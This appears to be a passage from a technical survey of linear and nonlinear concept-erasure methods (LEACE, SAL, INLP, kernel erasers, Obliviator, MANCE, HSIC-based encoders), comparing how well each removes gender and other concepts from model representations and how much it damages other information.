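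Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which move each point to the nearest point of a chosen subspace. Guardedness determines what the eraser must delete, but not the subspace in which the points end up. LEACE uses this freedom to rebuild part of what it deletes, using correlated features. The *LEACE* paper gives an example in which a first feature X₁ and a concept Z are independent and each is −1 or +1, and a second feature is X₁ + Z. An orthogonal projection sets the second feature to zero, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE sets it to X₁, which contains no information about Z, and halves the change to 1. In the six-point example the difference is smaller, with a change of 4.25 for LEACE and 4.57 for SAL.

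On BERT biographies, LEACE deleted one direction and reduced linear gender prediction to chance. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. After LEACE, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% and the TPR gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, probably because the new classifier could use the gender information that remains within professions. Refitting, which the INLP paper recommends for accuracy, can undo much of the fairness gain.

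The size of the change matters more when an eraser acts on many layers in turn. The *LEACE* paper removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models and measured how badly they then predicted text, in bits per byte. For LLaMA 7B, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, which is worse than the 2.90 from guessing by word frequencies alone. SAL raised the figure more than LEACE in all seven models, so an experimenter who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

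Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen a vector, and at some layers the numbers grew until the model produced no valid output. The remedy was to blend LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever LEACE alone would increase the total variance. Both matrices satisfy PΩ = 0, so any blend does too.

### Whether averages escape the objection to probes

Kumar and colleagues conjectured that every eraser guided by a probe would fail as INLP did. SAL, mean projection and LEACE train no probe. They avoid the particular fault the lemma describes because they use covariances, which are computed from every point and not only those nearest a boundary. If a main-task feature has no covariance with the concept, all three methods leave it unchanged.

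When the concept and the main task are correlated, however, the covariance also includes main-task features. The direction deleted from the six points, (1, 6), gives profession one-sixth of the weight of gender. This is much less than the equal weight in the max-margin probe, but deleting it still mixes gender into the profession feature. The points (1, 2) and (1, −3) share a profession and both began with a first feature of 1, but after SAL their first features are 0.65 and 1.46.

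Every linear eraser that guards the whole dataset has this problem, because PΩ = 0 requires deleting the entire covariance, including the part due to the main task. One-step methods that fully guard the dataset would therefore fail the MultiNLI test of Kumar and colleagues, as INLP did.

### Protecting the main task

LEACE minimises the change to the representation as a whole, but this does not necessarily minimise the harm to the main task. In the six-point example, the covariance between the profession feature and the profession label (+1 or −1) is 1 before erasure. SAL reduces it to 0.97 and LEACE to 0.89, although LEACE moves the points less.

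Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add the main task to the problem. Their projection must satisfy two conditions,

PΩ = 0 and PΩ_y = Ω_y,

where Ω_y is the covariance of the representations with the main-task label. The second condition means that any fixed linear score keeps exactly the same covariance with that label. Among the projections that meet both conditions, the method chooses the one that changes the representations least. Holstege and colleagues report that it preserves more main-task information than earlier erasers on the biographies and on WinoBias, a test of whether models link pronouns to stereotyped professions.

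For the six points, Ω_y is (1, 0), and the only matrix that deletes (1, 6) and preserves (1, 0) maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − x₂/6, 0). The profession covariance stays at 1, but the average squared change is 4.80, more than with SAL or LEACE.

The benefit is greatest when the rest of the network stays fixed. Projections that delete the same directions keep the same information and differ only in how they arrange it. SAL, LEACE and the new projection all leave the gender-positive points at 5, 4 and −9 along a line, up to scale. A final layer refitted without a penalty on large weights can therefore make the same predictions despite the different arrangements. The new projection leaves gender just as readable within each profession as SAL does.

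It also cannot help when Ω and Ω_y point in the same direction, because it would have to both delete and preserve that direction. This happens when a clean classifier's representations reveal the concept only through the main task.

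## Recovering erased concepts with nonlinear classifiers

After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of their own method, INLP, on the GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier could no longer predict gender. But a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on the same vectors, recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. They said they expected this, because INLP aims to block only linear classifiers. Shao and colleagues found the same with SAL. Two deletions stopped a linear classifier from predicting gender, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict it after 30 deletions.

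A network may not use the information that a probe can recover after erasure, so how much that information matters depends on how the vectors are used next. A single linear layer can use little of it, but nonlinear layers can use much more, as can anyone who obtains the vectors and wants to learn a person's gender.

### Why equal averages hide so little

SAL leaves the six example points on a line. Their first coordinates are 0.81, 0.65 and −1.46 for the gender-positive points and −0.81, −0.65 and 1.46 for the gender-negative ones. Both groups average zero, which is all that linear guardedness requires when defined by expected loss. But a rule that labels points positive below −1.1 and between 0 and 1.1, and negative everywhere else, classifies all six correctly. A neural network with three hidden units can compute this rule, and so can a cubic polynomial, since x(1.2 − x²) is positive for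 exactly the three gender-positive points.

Adding only x² to a linear classifier's inputs cannot lower the expected loss, because each group's values are the other's with the signs flipped, so x² has the same average in both. But the average of x³ is −0.77 in one group and 0.77 in the other. An eraser could therefore equalise the averages of x and x² across the groups and still leave gender fully recoverable.

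### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

An obvious remedy is to add nonlinear features, such as squares and products, to each representation and run a linear eraser on the enlarged vectors. Kernels make this practical. A kernel is a function κ(x, y) that gives the inner product of the enlarged versions of x and y without computing those vectors. For representations with two features, the polynomial kernel (γxᵀy + α)² corresponds to enlarged vectors with six features, and the Gaussian kernel to vectors with infinitely many.

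In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to R-LACE. In the R-LACE game, the predictor and the projection use the representations only through inner products, which a kernel can replace. Solving the kernelized game directly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, which is impractical beyond a few hundred, so the researchers approximated each kernel's feature space with 1,024 features, ran the ordinary game there and deleted one direction. Because users need erased vectors in the original space, the researchers also trained a separate neural network to move each original vector to a point whose features match the erased ones.

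They tested whether there is a single kernel for which erasing gender in its feature space prevents every nonlinear classifier from predicting gender. Before erasure, classifiers using each of the kernels predicted gender from the GloVe vectors with over 99% accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy after erasure. The polynomial classifier in the third column uses fixed settings that differ from those of the polynomial eraser in the first row.

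| Kernel used to erase | Classifier with the same kernel | Polynomial classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 97% |
| Learned mixture | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Equal mixture | 49% | 98% | 97% |

Erasure with a polynomial kernel reduced the accuracy of a classifier with the same kernel to 59%, though with a standard deviation of 15 points. A polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98%. The neural network, which had one hidden layer, reached 97% whichever kernel was used for erasure, so the nonlinear kernels protected against it no better than the linear one.

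The erasure did little damage to other information. The correlation between word similarities and human ratings was 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 afterwards. On BERT biographies, the Gaussian version reduced profession accuracy from 76.9% to 74.2%. Erasure also weakened stereotypes. A score for how closely men's and women's first names match scientific and artistic fields fell from 1.56 to about 0.74, but the linear kernel reduced it just as much as the nonlinear ones. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that protection against a diverse set of nonlinear classifiers remained an open problem.

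kSAL, the kernel version of SAL, seems to contradict this. It finds the directions in the kernel's feature space that covary most with the concept and deletes them. With two directions deleted, gender accuracy on GloVe fell from 99.9% to 44.5% for a polynomial kernel and from 95.7% to 50.2% for a Gaussian one. In each case, however, Shao and colleagues tested a classifier with the same kernel that they had used to erase. The kernels in the R-LACE study also gave some protection under that condition, and lost it when the classifier changed. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that existing erasers remove information only with respect to a specific class of classifiers.

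kSAL's effect on fairness was mixed. On BERT biographies, the polynomial version reduced the TPR gap from 0.33 to 0.25 without lowering accuracy, but the Gaussian version raised it from 0.23 to 0.31. Training was also slow, at about five hours for 15,000 examples.

### What later linear classifiers can recover

In a 2023 conference paper on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues worked out when an erased concept can be recovered even though every later classifier is linear. They measure the information available to a family of classifiers by how much the best one reduces cross-entropy loss compared with a guess that ignores the representation. *LEACE* later extended this definition to all convex losses.

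Their proof for a binary concept and a binary main task chains two classifiers. The first gives a yes-or-no answer to the main task, and the second uses that answer to predict gender. If each classifier can output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, the two steps amount to one classifier of the same kind applied directly to the representation. So if no such classifier can predict gender from the representation, none can predict it from the answers either.

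The theorem depends on the restriction to two probabilities. After SAL, ordinary logistic regression cannot predict gender from the six points, but the profession classifier's answers reveal gender for four of them. This is consistent with the theorem because a classifier restricted to two probabilities could already predict gender from the erased points. A companion result uses accuracy instead. If the genders are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by ε or more, a binary classifier's answers differ between the genders by at most 4ε in total.

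With four classes, the protection can fail completely. Let t be the first coordinate of a point after SAL, and suppose the classes have scores −3t − 2.2, −t, t and 3t − 2.2. The first class has the highest score when t is below −1.1, the second between −1.1 and 0, the third between 0 and 1.1, and the fourth above 1.1. Each score is linear, but the highest-scoring class reveals the gender of all six points. The paper's general theorem covers any data that linear boundaries can divide into single-gender regions.

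Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on BERT representations of biographies after applying R-LACE. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions leaked little about gender on average across 15 random pairs of professions. They then trained multiclass classifiers to leak gender rather than predict professions, and four to eight classes were enough to recover gender perfectly. The experiment therefore shows what someone could extract on purpose, but it is weaker evidence of how much an ordinary profession classifier leaks by accident.

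### Erasers designed to stop nonlinear classifiers

IGBP, which Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov introduced in 2023, keeps INLP's loop but uses a neural network as the probe. Each round moves the representations towards the probe's decision boundary, then trains a new probe. Density matching, a 2025 method by Saillenfest and Lemberger, is designed to make the whole distribution of representations the same in each group, whereas LEACE equalises only the averages. If the distributions matched exactly, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could tell the groups apart.

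Obliviator, which Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti introduced in 2025, has the same goal and uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC combines the covariances between all the kernel features of two variables into one number. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only if the variables are statistically independent. Obliviator trains an encoder to reduce the HSIC between its output and the concept while preserving dependence on the original representation. It then deletes the most predictive directions that remain in the kernel's feature space and repeats both steps. It must estimate HSIC from a finite sample with approximate features, so a value near zero does not prove independence. Its output can also have a different number of dimensions from the input, and then it cannot be put back into the network.

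In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), the last two also coauthors of INLP, focus on limiting the damage caused by erasure. They assume that natural representations occupy only a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold, and that moving representations out of this region tends to corrupt other information. MANCE (Manifold Aware Concept Erasure) is therefore designed to keep edited representations within the manifold.

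In each round, MANCE uses a neural-network probe to compute a gradient for every representation, which is the direction in which a small move would change the probe's prediction most. It then finds the nearest unedited representations and the main directions in which they vary. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation. Finally, it reduces the representation's component along this adjusted gradient, but never moves the representation by more than a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. The full procedure takes 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds.

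MANCE++ adds two linear steps at the start. It applies LEACE, then deletes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. These steps would not be enough for the six points, because the two groups have equal averages and equal variances after LEACE. The interval rule would still work, and only the later rounds could remove the information it uses.

### How well the newer methods work

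Avitan and colleagues compared these methods on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts: gender in the biographies, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the safety of a response. To measure damage, they used a second property for each concept, respectively profession, answer preference and helpfulness. After erasing the concept from a middle layer, they trained a new neural network with 128 hidden units to recover it.

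The table covers edits that reduced accuracy on the second property by at most five points. Leakage is measured in percentage points above the majority guess, and "at chance" means within half a point of that guess.

| Eraser | Mean leakage | Cases within the damage limit, of 39 | Cases at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.7 | 39 | 8 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
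| MANCE | 1.8 | 39 | 24 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 38 | 34 |

Leakage varied widely between concepts, which the averages do not show. For sycophancy, LEACE alone left about 13 points of leakage, but LEACE followed by the variance step left 0.3. Both steps are linear, so this concept did not need a nonlinear eraser. For gender, the same two steps left 15 points. MANCE++ reduced recovery of gender to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none.

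Coverage matters more when the damage limit is stricter. With a limit of one point, MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 33 of the 39 cases and left 1.6 points of leakage in those cases, while Obliviator stayed within it in all 39 and left 4.3 points. Avitan and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that Obliviator met the limits in only 13 to 19 cases, but this conflicts with their main results, where 13 is the number of cases it reduced to chance.

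They also erased 40 facial attributes from image representations. Neither method was clearly better when the properties to be preserved were those most correlated with the target, such as wearing lipstick when erasing "male". At the five-point limit, MANCE++ covered 38 attributes with an average leakage of 2.5 points, and Obliviator covered 30 with no leakage.

The language-model test probably somewhat overstates how well MANCE++ works. For every method that works in rounds, Avitan and colleagues reported the round with the least leakage within the damage limit, and they chose it using the same test examples they used for the final score. Someone who had to choose the round in advance would probably get a worse result. The network that measured leakage was also of the same general type as the probes that guide MANCE, but smaller, with 128 hidden units instead of 512. In the kernel study,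 protection collapsed when the type of classifier changed, so tests with quite different classifiers would be more convincing.

To test whether the manifold constraint caused the improvement, Avitan and colleagues ran MANCE++ without it. Leakage rose to 10.0 points, and only 32 cases stayed within the five-point limit. This supports their premise, but the altered version also used one fixed step size instead of a separate limit for each point. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the edits' direction.

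MANCE++ is also slow. Erasing gender from one model's representations took about eight minutes on a powerful GPU, compared with under five minutes for INLP, 20 to 24 seconds for Obliviator and 4 seconds for LEACE. MANCE++ must then search the stored representations for the neighbours of each new input, whereas LEACE applies one fixed formula.

### A guarantee under ideal conditions

A probe that fails to find a concept does not prove that the concept is gone, and Avitan and colleagues accept that their results are measurements, not guarantees. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, offer a guarantee that holds under ideal conditions. Their encoder turns each representation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the representation from the code and the concept label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the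 code does not need to contain it. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(code, concept),

where λ sets how much weight to give to erasure.

If the code is statistically independent of the concept, no classifier can use it to predict the concept better than chance. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is also perfect, the code keeps all the other information in the representation. In practice, training does not fully achieve either condition.

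The proof also assumes that the other information is independent of the concept, which is false for gender and profession. In the six-point example, profession partly predicts gender, so a code that revealed everyone's profession could never be independent of gender. Simai and colleagues simulated this conflict. As they strengthened the link between the concept and one other feature, the concept stayed hidden, but the code gradually lost that feature. The trade-off that Kumar and colleagues showed in linear erasure also applies to nonlinear erasure, and more strictly, because the eraser must remove every kind of dependence.

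The method still performed well on real data. On BERT representations of biographies, it reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, close to the 53.7% from always guessing the more common gender, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it could use profession labels. On representations from LLaMA, a larger language model, the new method kept profession accuracy at about 81%, compared with 66% to 74% for Obliviator, but gender accuracy was still about 63%.

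Simai and colleagues measured leakage with a network of five hidden layers, larger than the one Avitan and colleagues used, and kept the highest gender accuracy from three training attempts. They warn that the smaller networks common in earlier work underestimate leakage. However, they trained each eraser five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. Neither 2026 paper compares the two methods, and their figures come from different probes and data splits, so the figures do not show which method erases more.

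A new classifier can use the 512-number code, but the code cannot directly replace a vector inside the original network. Decoding it back to full size requires choosing a value for the concept and introduces reconstruction errors. When Simai and colleagues used decoded vectors in a language model while it generated text, its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding with the concept left unchanged did similar damage, so almost all of the increase came from reconstruction errors. A larger code brought perplexity down to 10.9. The errors remain an obstacle for amnesic probing, which puts the edited vector back into the network.
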